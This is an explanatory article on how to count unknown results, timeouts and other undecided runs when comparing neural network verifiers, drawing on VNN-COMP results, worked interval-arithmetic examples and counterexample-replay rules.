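# Counting unknown results and timeouts when comparing neural network verifiers

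## What a verifier is asked and what it can answer

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this for most networks, because each test checks the output for only one input, and the inputs vary continuously, so no number of tests covers them all. A verifier is a program that reasons about the whole set at once. It may prove that the requirement holds or find an input that violates it, but often it stops without a result or runs out of time. Anyone who compares verifiers has to decide how to count these runs, and that depends on what each possible answer means.

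The field has compared its tools at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The organisers founded it because practitioners struggled to choose among a growing number of specialised tools (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*). Thirteen verifiers entered the 2026 edition, whose benchmarks (sets of related problems) held 3,618 instances. Each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

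### Two properties

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Write f for the function that the whole network computes. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field's methods, state the verification question as an implication:

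$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

A property consists of a set of inputs 𝒳 and a set of acceptable outputs 𝒴. It holds only if the network's output is in 𝒴 for every x in 𝒳. A single counterexample, meaning an x in 𝒳 whose output falls outside 𝒴, is enough to refute it.

A popular property in image classification is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that the network labels correctly, and let an adversary change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. The input set is then

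$$\mathcal{X} = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

where the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel. The output set contains every list of class scores in which the correct class comes out on top. If the property holds, no permitted change to the image alters its label.

The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five measurements: the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues,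 2025) puts one of the original properties, Property 3, in plain words: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". The input set is a box of distances, angles and speeds for this situation, and the output set contains every list of scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. The property depends on what the inputs mean and refers to no particular data point, unlike local robustness, which needs only a measure of distance between inputs.

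Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used a verifier of the same name to check ten properties of these networks. Property 3 held on all 42 networks they tried. They also tested local robustness on one of the networks, around one arbitrarily chosen input. Reluplex proved in 609 seconds that changes of up to 0.025 never alter the advice. When they allowed changes of up to 0.05, it found a counterexample in 24 seconds, because the larger set of inputs included one.

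### Why "unsat" means safe

Most verifiers print neither "safe" nor "unsafe". They print "unsat" and "sat", and newcomers regularly read the two the wrong way round. The words come from satisfiability solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true. Such a solver cannot take the claim "every input behaves well" as it stands, so the claim goes in upside down, as a description of an input that behaves badly. Brix and colleagues write the two forms out. The property is a statement about all inputs, and the formula that the tool receives is a statement that some input exists:

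$$\exists x : x \in \mathcal{X} \;\wedge\; f(x) \notin \mathcal{Y}$$

If some x satisfies this formula, the tool prints "sat", and that x is a counterexample. If the tool proves that none does, it prints "unsat", and the property holds.

| Outcome | Usual printed form | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| safe | unsat | no input in the set breaks the property |
| unsafe | sat | at least one input in the set breaks it |
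| unknown | unknown | nothing: the tool stopped by itself without an answer |
| timeout | timeout | nothing: the run reached its time limit |

A run is undecided if it returns "unknown", times out, crashes or fails in some other way.

VNN-COMP follows the same convention. Its specification files use a text format named VNN-LIB, and the rules treat each file as the definition of a counterexample. Cordeiro and colleagues list this as a weakness of the format as of 2025, because the person writing the file has to negate the property by hand. For Property 3, the negation requires the score of "clear of conflict" to be no higher than any of the other four scores. For robustness in a ten-class problem, it requires at least one of the nine wrong classes to match or beat the right one. If the writer forgets to negate the property, the answer will still be correct for the file as written, but "sat"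 will mean only that some input satisfies the property.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never returns "safe" when the property is violated. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always returns "safe" or "unsafe".

The literature defines these terms slightly differently. Liu and colleagues define soundness as above, but they call a verifier complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. They treat termination, which means finishing after a finite number of steps, as a third requirement. Katz and colleagues use "sound" more broadly, so that a false "sat" also breaks soundness. The narrow sense is better for comparing tools because a false "unsafe" is easier to expose than a false "safe". An "unsafe" answer can come with an input that anyone may run through the network, while a "safe" answer usually comes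 with nothing to check.

An "unknown" bears on completeness alone. It makes no claim about the property, so it cannot be a false one. A program that printed "unknown" for every instance without opening the network file would be perfectly sound, and perfectly useless, which is why soundness on its own says little in favour of a tool. (Proofs of soundness also tend to assume exact arithmetic, while most tools compute with rounded floating-point numbers.)

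### Over-approximation, with an example

Sound verifiers return "unknown" mostly because they work with an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on 𝒳 and may contain others. If this set lies inside 𝒴, so do the real outputs, and the property holds. If part of the set lies outside 𝒴, that part may consist entirely of outputs the network never produces.

In principle, a verifier can compute the output set of a ReLU network exactly. Liu and colleagues describe a method, ExactReach, that does this by tracking the set as a collection of polytopes (flat-sided bodies). The number of polytopes grows exponentially with each layer, so larger networks require approximation.

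The simplest approximation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound for every node through the network. Suppose a node has weights w and constant b, and the values that feed it lie between ℓ and u. Split the weights into their positive part w₊ and their negative part w₋. Before the ReLU, the node's value then lies between

$$w_+\ell + w_-u + b \quad\text{and}\quad w_+u + w_-\ell + b$$

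and applying the ReLU to both ends gives the bounds that pass to the next layer.

A network with one input and two hidden nodes is enough to show what goes wrong. Let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1]$$

When x is positive, only the left-hand term is active, and when x is negative, only the right-hand term is. So y = |x|, and the true outputs fill the interval [0, 1]. The property "y is at most 1.5" is therefore true, while "y is at most 0.5" is false because y reaches 1.

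Interval arithmetic bounds each node separately. One hidden node receives x and the other receives −x, and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. After the ReLU, each node's value lies in [0, 1], so their sum, the output y, lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but loose, because interval arithmetic does not track that the two nodes share an input. An output of 2 would need both nodes to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

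The bounds [0, 2] prove neither "y is at most 1.5" nor "y is at most 0.5", because the upper bound of 2 exceeds both limits. They do not refute either property, because [0, 2] also contains outputs that satisfy it. A verifier that relies on these bounds therefore returns "unknown" for both properties, although the first is true and the second is false. Someone who sees only "unknown" cannot tell whether the property is true or false.

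If the tool printed "unsafe" whenever its bounds extended outside 𝒴, it would be right about 0.5 and wrong about 1.5. Liu and colleagues warn that a solver can report a violation because its enlarged output set extends outside 𝒴 even though the true set does not. Bounds alone justify "unsafe" only in the unusual case where the whole enclosure lies outside 𝒴, so that every input is a counterexample. Otherwise, a sound tool of this kind can answer only "safe" or "unknown". It can still be useful, since it would prove "y is at most 2" immediately.

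### Splitting the problem

A verifier can tighten loose bounds by splitting the input set into pieces and bounding each piece separately. Suppose it splits the example at x = 0. On [−1, 0], the node that receives x outputs exactly 0 because its input is never positive, and the other node's output lies in [0, 1], so the sum is in [0, 1]. On [0, 1], the other node outputs 0 and the node that receives x has output in [0, 1], so the sum is again in [0, 1]. The two halves cover the whole input set and both upper bounds are below 1.5, so the verifier can return "safe" for "y is at most 1.5".

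This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output over a region and discards the region if the bounds prove the property there. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the step on the parts. It returns "safe" when no region remains and "unsafe" as soon as it finds a counterexample. Some tools split by halving the input range, often along its longest side. Others pick a single ReLU and treat its active and inactive cases as separate subproblems. In the example, the cut at zero does both, because both ReLUs switch there.

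Splitting the input range takes longer to refute the property "y is at most 0.5". After the cut at zero, y still has an upper bound of 1 on both halves. Halving [0, 1] proves the property on [0, 0.5] but leaves [0.5, 1] undecided. Halving again produces the piece [0.75, 1], where y lies between 0.75 and 1, so every input there violates the property. Evaluating the network at x = 1 is much quicker, since it gives y = 1 and refutes the property in one evaluation.

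### Why tools also search for counterexamples

That shortcut explains why incomplete verifiers usually pair their bounds with a direct search for bad inputs. The bounds can establish only "safe", and the search can establish only "unsafe". If the search finds no bad input, the question remains open, as Brix and colleagues stress. In the example, testing only x = 0.2 and x = −0.4 would give outputs of 0.2 and 0.4, neither of which violates "y is at most 0.5".

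SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, uses little more than this design. It starts with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges an input in the direction most likely to break the property while keeping it inside the permitted set. If the attack fails, the tool computes bounds that are more refined than plain intervals, then tightens them. It does no splitting, and prints "unsat" if the bounds prove the property and "unknown" if they do not.

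Ladner and colleagues credit SuperSimple with 1,007 "sat" (unsafe) and 544 "unsat" (safe) results on the competition's main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to bounds of the same family, had 1,182 and 1,982. A plain attack reached about 85 per cent of the winner's "unsafe" count, while bounds without splitting reached about 27 per cent of its "safe" count. The gap is wider for proofs, as one would expect, but the comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, the organisers count it in 17 benchmarks against 24 for α,β-CROWN, and they list 14 of its results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

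Counting a failed search as a proof would make a tool unsound, and SobolBox, one of the entrants, comes close to doing this by design. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by numerical optimisation, and prints "unsat" when the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. This range is an under-approximation, so it may leave out outputs that the network does produce. In the example, the samples −0.5, 0 and 0.5 yield outputs in [0, 0.5] and would appear to confirm "y is at most 0.5". The tool's own description calls its "unsat" results "high-confidence but unsound". They may well be right most of the time, but they are a different kind of answer from an "unsat" given by a bounding method, and readers cannot tell the two apart in a table that puts both in one column.

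### Complete verifiers and the time limit

Branch and bound over the two cases of each ReLU is complete for ReLU networks, provided the verifier uses an exact solver on subproblems with no undecided ReLUs. This is because there are finitely many combinations of cases, and the network is linear within each one. But a network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues prove that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast on every instance.

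Verification is much easier in practice than in the worst case. In the ACAS Xu runs that Reluplex finished, the depth of nested splits stayed well below 300, the number of ReLUs in each network, and splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed all the rest. Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound and complete, but some of their runs timed out. Property 1 held on 41 networks and was undecided on the other four, and Property 7, which concerns a single network, was also undecided. The completeness proof guarantees an eventual answer but not one before the cutoff, the time limit at which the run ends, so a complete verifier with a cutoff is incomplete in practice.

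Another experiment in the same paper shows how little a timeout reveals. Katz and colleagues ran six solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per query. All eight queries had the answer "sat", meaning that a counterexample existed. Reluplex solved every one, each within 93 seconds. Two general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within a second or so and timed out on the other five. Its logs showed that those five were the queries where it had to split into cases. In all five, a counterexample existed that Gurobi had not found in four hours.

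Faster tools have moved this boundary, but they still time out on some properties. The proposer of a benchmark in the 2026 competition ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each of six image classifiers, with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out, or 4.99 per cent. With the same verifier and time limit, the rate ranged from 1.32 per cent on one network to 14.33 per cent on another, so a timeout rate depends on the network and the property set as well as the tool.

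In practice, a timeout still differs from an "unknown" because more time may turn the timeout into an answer. SuperSimple has already run all its steps when it returns "unknown", so more time won't change that result.

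## Recording the outcome of every run

If a results file records both SuperSimple's "unknown" and another tool's timeout as "undecided", readers can't tell whether a tool needed more time, more memory, tighter bounds or a bug fix. VNN-COMP gives developers little reason to separate these cases, because it awards zero points for a timeout, a runtime error or an "unknown". Anyone who wants to learn from the failures should record nine outcomes separately.

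| Outcome | What it implies about the property | What it implies about the tool | What more time would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | it holds, if the tool is sound | the method was strong enough | nothing |
| unsafe, with a counterexample | it is violated, once someone has checked the input | the search succeeded | nothing |
| unsafe, without a counterexample | nothing certain | it cannot output the input, or its reasoning is faulty | nothing |
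| unknown | nothing | the method reached its end without an answer | usually nothing |
| timeout | nothing | it was too slow for this instance and this limit | it may bring an answer |
| out of memory | nothing | it needed more memory than it had | nothing, unless memory grows too |
| crash | nothing | the tool or its installation has a fault | nothing until someone fixes the fault |
| unsupported network or property | nothing | it lacks a feature | nothing until someone adds the feature |
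| not run | nothing | nothing | a first run might settle the property |

### The printed word and the real outcome

A tool's output often does not match these categories. For example, SobolBox prints "unknown" for every network whose effective input dimension exceeds 21,201, the limit of its sampling method. The correct entry is "unsupported", because SobolBox did not try to decide the property.

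Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developer's account of several problems with Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition. These problems belong in different rows of the table. Agate could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input, which is a gap in its support for networks. Its parser did not accept strict inequalities, which is a gap in its support for properties. Rewriting the specification can sometimes work around a parser's limits, but a missing operation needs new code. A late bug also made Agate's counterexamples invalid, so the files it returned could not show that those properties were violated, though some may well be.

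A results file also needs an entry for each instance that was not run. Bright's developers, whose tool handles fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, list 11 of the competition's 30 benchmarks as the ones they entered. If the file omitted the instances from the other benchmarks, a reader could not tell whether the team had not entered them, the organisers had run out of money or a script had failed to start.

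### When undecided runs end

The difference between a timeout and an early "unknown" matters most. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each outcome occurs in a large experiment on eight software verifiers, which are general tools for checking programs. These tools reason about the C code that implements a network, including its rounding errors, whereas most neural network verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact.

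The benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs, ranging from a single activation function to full networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The expected answer is "safe" for 450 of them and "unsafe" for 462. Each run had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four cores, and the tools kept the settings that their developers had chosen for a 2024 software verification competition. Of the 7,296 runs, 11 per cent gave a correct answer and 3 per cent a wrong one. The other 6,278 ended as follows, with "answered" covering right and wrong answers together:

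| Tool | Answered | Timeout | Out of memory | Unknown | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 14 | 4 | 0 | 894 | 0 |
| CBMC | 492 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 340 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 292 | 265 | 0 | 318 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 390 | 152 | 361 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 539 | 211 | 0 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 59 | 482 | 58 | 0 | 313 |
| Pinaka | 197 | 243 | 292 | 0 | 180 |
| UAutomizer | 48 | 754 | 1 | 106 | 3 |
| All | 1,018 | 2,704 | 1,059 | 1,361 | 1,154 |

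Manino and colleagues also plotted when the runs ended. More than half of the undecided runs ended close to the 900-second limit, but almost a third ended in the first few seconds, so doubling the limit would not change their outcome. They conclude that many of the tools reject a large number of programs.

Only 43 per cent of the undecided runs are labelled "timeout", although more than half ended near the time limit. Part of the gap arises because CBMC returns an error code when it runs out of time. But even if all 340 of its errors were timeouts, the share would rise only to 48 per cent, so some of the runs that ended near the limit must have other labels. A results file therefore needs to include each run's stopping time as well as its label.

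The record also needs the reason for each outcome, because tools use the same word for different events. UAutomizer returned "unknown" on some programs because it over-approximated the function tanh and could not complete the proof. This is the same kind of failure as the loose interval bounds on y = |x|, and a tighter approximation might fix it. 2LS also returned "unknown", but its log lists mathematical functions that it refuses to process. Only 180 of the programs call functions of this kind, so the 894 refusals probably have other causes too. DIVINE's log files give no reason for its 361 unknowns.

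Errors also have different causes. CPAChecker stopped on programs that use memset, a standard C function for filling memory, and its error message included the setting that would enable support for it. Recording only "error", or worse, "undecided", hides a fix that users could try in a minute and may lead them to conclude that the networks were too hard.

A second experiment in the same study shows how much a merged count can hide. The tools often failed on mathematical functions because they had no code for them, so Manino and colleagues supplied the code from MUSL, an existing C library. CPAChecker's errors fell from 318 to 193. Its timeouts rose from 292 to 392, and it gave 26 more answers, of which 17 were wrong. The total number of undecided runs fell only from 875 to 849, which looks like almost no change. In fact about 100 runs had moved from a category where more time is useless to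 one where it might help. (The wrong answers are a separate worry, and a reason to check answers before counting them.)

Two runs that time out may have stopped in different phases. On one family of networks, ESBMC's memory use grew with network size, then dropped sharply above about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues think the larger instances ran out of time in an early phase, before the solver that uses most of the memory had started. If so, a faster solver would not help with the larger networks. Recording each run's peak memory and the last phase it reached would show whether this happened.

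Dedicated neural network verifiers handle far larger networks, so these proportions would not apply to them, but the habit of merging outcomes does. Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) already counted timeouts as "unknown" in *NeuroCodeBench*, their report on an earlier version of the benchmark with 607 properties, and estimated that timeouts made up about half of the "unknown" results.

### What the timeouts have in common

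A timeout shows that a tool was too slow, but not why. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tried to find out why by measuring the instances. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, generates networks and properties that are safe by design. They ran five verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum) on 225 such instances, mostly with a 600-second limit. For 22 of these, which use polynomial networks, the "safe" label rests on a numerical search for violations, not a full proof. They also ran 120 instances from two older benchmarks, MNIST_fc and oval21, with a 360-second limit.

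For every instance, they calculated a "difficulty profile" of five numbers, none of which requires access to a verifier's internals. Four of them (all but the unstable fraction) are calculated from the margin μ(x), the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A robustness property holds if the margin stays positive over the whole input set.

- The smallest margin, M, is the lowest value of μ(x) found by sampling. A small positive value suggests that the property only just holds.
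- The interval gap, G, measures how loose interval arithmetic is on this instance. If L is the lower bound that interval arithmetic gives for the margin, then G = (M − L) / |M|, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
- The unstable fraction, U, is the share of ReLU nodes whose interval bounds lie on both sides of zero, so that the verifier cannot tell whether they are active.
- The local complexity, A, is the logarithm of the number of distinct slopes of the margin that turn up among the samples, after scaling and rounding.
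- The effective dimension, d, shows how many inputs the margin is sensitive to. It is the average of the following ratio over the samples, again with a tiny constant left out:

$$\frac{\|\nabla\mu(x)\|_1^2}{\|\nabla\mu(x)\|_2^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if a single input accounts for all the sensitivity, and r if r inputs share it equally.

The network y = |x| with the property "y is at most 1.5" makes a convenient example. Its margin is 1.5 − |x|, and the lowest value on [−1, 1] is 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for y, so its lower bound for the margin is −0.5, and the gap is (0.5 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 2. Both hidden nodes are unstable. The margin rises on the left half and falls on the right, so it has two slopes. The table compares these values with those for the half [0, 1], after a split at zero:

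| Measure | On [−1, 1] | On [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| smallest margin M | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| interval gap G | 2 | 0 |
| unstable fraction U | 1 | 0 |
| local complexity A | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0 |
| effective dimension d | 1 | 1 |

The split leaves the property exactly as close to failing as before, but removes everything else that made it hard to prove.

To relate the profile to timeouts, Troxell and colleagues calculated an AUC for each measure, which is the probability that a randomly chosen timed-out instance has a higher value than a randomly chosen solved one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the measure does not separate the two groups, and an AUC below 0.5 means timed-out instances tend to have lower values, as expected for the smallest margin. The measures also interact, since a high share of unstable nodes had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was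 small.

The last 16 instances of MNIST_fc all have an interval gap of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest of that benchmark, so loose bounds probably make them hard to verify. In oval21, seven consecutive instances that at most two verifiers could prove all have an effective dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc. These instances seem to be hard because many inputs matter, so splitting the input range one coordinate at a time is unlikely to help much.

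Some of the generated networks are designed to isolate one difficulty. In one family of 14 instances, hidden nodes come in pairs that receive opposite signals, like x and −x in the example, and at least one node of each pair is always active. A verifier that bounds the nodes separately does not account for this link. PyRAT proved all 14 instances and α,β-CROWN 13, while NeuralSAT proved six and Marabou two. Another family has a local complexity of zero and an effective dimension near zero, but the verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew. Tighter bounds would help more there than a better way of splitting.

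This is good evidence that timeouts have different causes, but weaker evidence that these five numbers identify the cause of a particular timeout. Troxell and colleagues tried many other measures and dropped most of them because they were poorly related to running times or timeouts, so the reported associations may partly reflect that selection. They repeated few runs with different random seeds, and they do not claim that the profile alone predicts running time. They also used a server with 32 processor cores, whereas α,β-CROWN ran with a graphics processor in VNN-COMP 2026 and might have timed out less often in their tests if it had used one. The measures are still useful columns in a results file, because anyone can calculate them later for the instances that failed.

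The same experiments show why unsupported networks need their own label. PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum proved none of the 22 polynomial instances, but PyRAT timed out on them while the other two returned errors. Across all 225 instances, Marabou proved 54 per cent and α,β-CROWN 86 per cent. But Marabou could not process 57 of them, which use polynomial networks or attention (the mechanism behind language models). On the remaining 168, Marabou proved 73 per cent and α,β-CROWN 85 per cent. Both comparisons are fair. The first reflects the missing support, which matters to a user with an attention network, while the second is better for comparing proof methods.

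### Runs that stop on a forecast

A verifier may also stop a run early because it is likely to time out. A branch-and-bound tool can track how many regions remain open and how quickly its bounds improve, and a model trained on earlier runs can use this information to predict whether the run will finish in time. Stopping early saves a lot of computing time, but a wrong prediction will sometimes end a run that would have succeeded.

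When a tool stops a run early because it forecasts that the run won't finish within the time limit, the log should give the forecast as the reason, together with the stopping time and, if the tool provides it, the estimated chance of finishing. The label "unknown" suggests that the method had nothing left to try, and "timeout" suggests that it used the full limit. If the limit is 600 seconds and the tool gives up after 40, the run shows only that the tool needs more than 40 seconds. Rerunning a random sample of these instances to the full limit would help estimate how many answers were lost by stopping early.

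### "Safe" with a probability attached

Some tools return "safe" without a proof. NNV and n2v, two related entrants in the 2026 competition, offer a method based on conformal prediction as well as exact and over-approximating methods. The conformal method runs the network on a sample of inputs and computes output bounds that should hold, with a stated probability, for a new input drawn in the same way. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the NNV team's explanation that this method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

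Such a result can be valuable if the inputs in use resemble the sample. But it does not rule out a counterexample, and an adversary would look for the rare inputs that random sampling misses. The log should therefore mark these answers as "safe, probabilistic" and record the probability and the sampling distribution. Each run needs its own label, because one tool may use either method. SobolBox's "unsat" needs a third label, because it comes with neither a proof nor a stated probability.

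### What to write down

A common interface would make some of this easier. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a standard command line for starting verifiers, which also lets them report their capabilities. The standard defines subsets of its language that a verifier may support, so an evaluator could use the reported capabilities to identify many unsupported instances before running anything. Ladner and colleagues hope to adopt the command line in the next competition. In 2026, tools still fell back to version 1.0 files when they encountered constructs they did not recognize, so the log should include the version that the tool read.

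The program that launches the runs has to record the exit code, the time and the peak memory from outside the tool, because no interface can make a tool report every outcome itself. For example, if the operating system kills a process for using too much memory, the process cannot print its outcome. The launching program should also save the tool's full output, because the reason for a failure may appear only there.

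The log needs separate fields for the word the tool printed and the outcome the evaluator assigned. Some tools stop just before the cutoff and print "unknown", although more time might have produced an answer. The invented entry below shows such a run, with each column of the log on its own line. The evaluator has classed it as a timeout but kept the original word, so that anyone who disagrees can reclassify it.

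| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| run | 000417 |
| tool, version and settings | ExampleVerifier 2.3, commit 7f3a91c, default settings |
| network | acas_1_1.onnx, with file checksum |
| property | prop_3.vnnlib, format version 2.0, with file checksum |
| machine and random seed | 8 cores, no graphics processor; seed 1 |
| limits | 116 s elapsed time; 16 GB memory |
| elapsed time and processor time | 115.2 s; 803.6 s |
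| peak memory | 3.1 GB |
| printed result | unknown |
| exit code | 0 |
| assigned outcome | timeout |
| reason | the tool's own limit of 115 s |
| last phase reached | branch and bound, 2,318 regions open |
| type of guarantee | none, because there was no answer |
| counterexample file and check | none |
| full output | logs/000417.txt |

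## Checking answers before counting them

A "safe" or "unsafe" entry in the log may be wrong, so the evaluator has to decide whether to accept it before adding it to a total. The evaluator can test an "unsafe" answer directly by replaying the counterexample. Most "safe" answers include nothing to replay, so evaluators have only indirect checks, which miss some errors.

VNN-COMP's rules reflect this difference. When tools disagree about an instance, the organisers require the tool that claims a violation to prove it with a valid counterexample (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

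### Replaying a counterexample

To replay a counterexample, the evaluator checks that the input is in the input set, runs the network on it, and checks that the output violates the property. Take the network y = |x| on [−1, 1] again, with the property "y is at most 0.5". If a tool returns "unsafe" with x = 0.7, the evaluator confirms that 0.7 is between −1 and 1 and runs the network. The output is 0.7, which is more than 0.5, so the counterexample is valid.

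Rounding can move an input outside its allowed range. Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. If a pixel may take values up to 0.1, the closest 32-bit number to that limit is about 0.1000000015, which is slightly too large. Attacks often push pixels to the edge of their range, so a tool that rounds inputs when it saves them can make a valid counterexample invalid. Leaving a tiny gap between the input and the edge avoids the problem.

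When running the network, the evaluator should ignore any output values that the tool supplies. In 2025, some counterexample files lacked these values, and others had values that differed from the organisers' own. The organisers discarded all the supplied values and recomputed the outputs with ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks in the ONNX file format. Anyone who does the same should fix and record the program's version, the processor and the numerical precision.

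The last step checks whether the output satisfies the negated property in the specification file. Under that property, a tie between the right class and a wrong one is enough to violate robustness.

A counterexample that fails the replay does not show whether the property holds, since the property may still be violated elsewhere in the set, possibly very close by. The log should record which step failed. An input just outside the set suggests a rounding error, while an unreadable file suggests a bug in the code that writes counterexamples, like the one in Agate.

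### Why the hardware matters

Rounding can also change the output. Manino and colleagues explain that floating-point arithmetic introduces a small error after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). With 32-bit floating-point numbers, let a be 100,000,000, b be −100,000,000 and c be 1. Adding a and b first gives 0, and adding c gives 1. Adding b and c first gives −99,999,999, which the format cannot represent exactly. The result is rounded to −100,000,000, and adding a gives 0.

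A single node may add thousands of products, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from an ordinary processor. Libraries also offer several algorithms for convolution, which agree in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two class scores are almost equal. A search that stops at the first violation it finds will often stop at a near tie.

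The organisers found this problem while preparing the 2025 results. Wu's message to the competition's mailing list, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (2025), described inputs that were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues say they had not discovered the issue in earlier competitions. The organisers then published two sets of results. For one, they required the output of each replayed counterexample to violate the specification with no tolerance, and for the other they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

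### Two sets of results in 2025

The choice of tolerance made a large difference to some tools' results. The table gives the counts for the regular track, with a single column for "unsafe" answers because their number was the same under both rules.

| Tool | Unsafe | Safe, zero tolerance | Safe, 10⁻⁶ | Wrong, zero tolerance | Wrong, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,082 | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
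| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 946 | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 786 | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 354 | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 317 | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox lost 382 accepted "safe" answers and gained 382 wrong ones. Every other tool whose counts changed also gained as many wrong answers as it lost "safe" ones, and 433 answers moved from "safe" to "wrong" in all. Once the organisers accept a counterexample from one tool, every "safe" answer on the same instance becomes an error. A looser test for counterexamples therefore turns more "safe" answers into errors, even though the runs that produced them haven't changed.

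All of SobolBox's 382 lost answers come from one benchmark, safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN decided every instance, with 433 "safe" and 647 "unsafe" answers, and received full credit under both rules. In the zero-tolerance results, SobolBox also received credit for 795 "safe" answers. So both tools must have earned points on at least 362 instances where SobolBox answered "safe" and α,β-CROWN answered "unsafe". With the tolerance, SobolBox's accepted "safe" answers fell to 413 and its wrong answers rose from 21 to 403.

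Chance differences between machines may not explain this. Five tools each received credit for between 636 and 647 "unsafe" answers on safeNLP, but none of their counterexamples refuted SobolBox on those 382 instances under the strict rule. A systematic cause would fit better, such as inputs that lie exactly on the edge of the set and round outwards, though the published counts are not enough to confirm it.

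Only fifth and sixth place swapped in the overall ranking. NNV fell from 796.4 to 697.3 points, while nnenum rose from 740.3 to 740.8. Almost all of NNV's loss came from CIFAR100, a benchmark of 200 image-classification instances. NNV had answered "safe" on 190 of them, which gave it the highest score on the benchmark under the strict rule. With the tolerance, 19 of these answers became errors because counterexamples to them now counted as valid, and NNV's score on the benchmark dropped to zero.

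SobolBox comes with no claim that its "safe" answers are sound, so the results with a tolerance probably describe it better. But a tolerance can also cause a correct proof to be counted as wrong. In the running example, "y is at most 1" is true, because y reaches 1 and never exceeds it. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the output, the input x = 1 counts as a counterexample, and a tool that proved the property gets a penalty. PyRAT's two extra errors may be of this kind. They come from MetaRoom, a benchmark about small camera movements, where PyRAT answered "safe" on 97 instances and "unsafe" on three, while three other tools each answered "unsafe" on five. The counts don't show which answer was right on the other two.

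### The 2026 rule

For the 2026 competition, the organisers separated two questions that the earlier rules had combined: whether a tool deserves credit for its counterexample, and whether that counterexample proves another tool wrong. Under the new test, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on a CPU with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python, and sort the results as follows.

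| Input | Output of the reference run | Credit for the tool | Effect on "safe" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the set | breaks the property exactly | full points | counts them as wrong |
| in the set | falls short by at most 10⁻⁴ | full points | none |
| in the set | falls short by more than 10⁻⁴ | penalty | none |
| outside the set | any | penalty | none |

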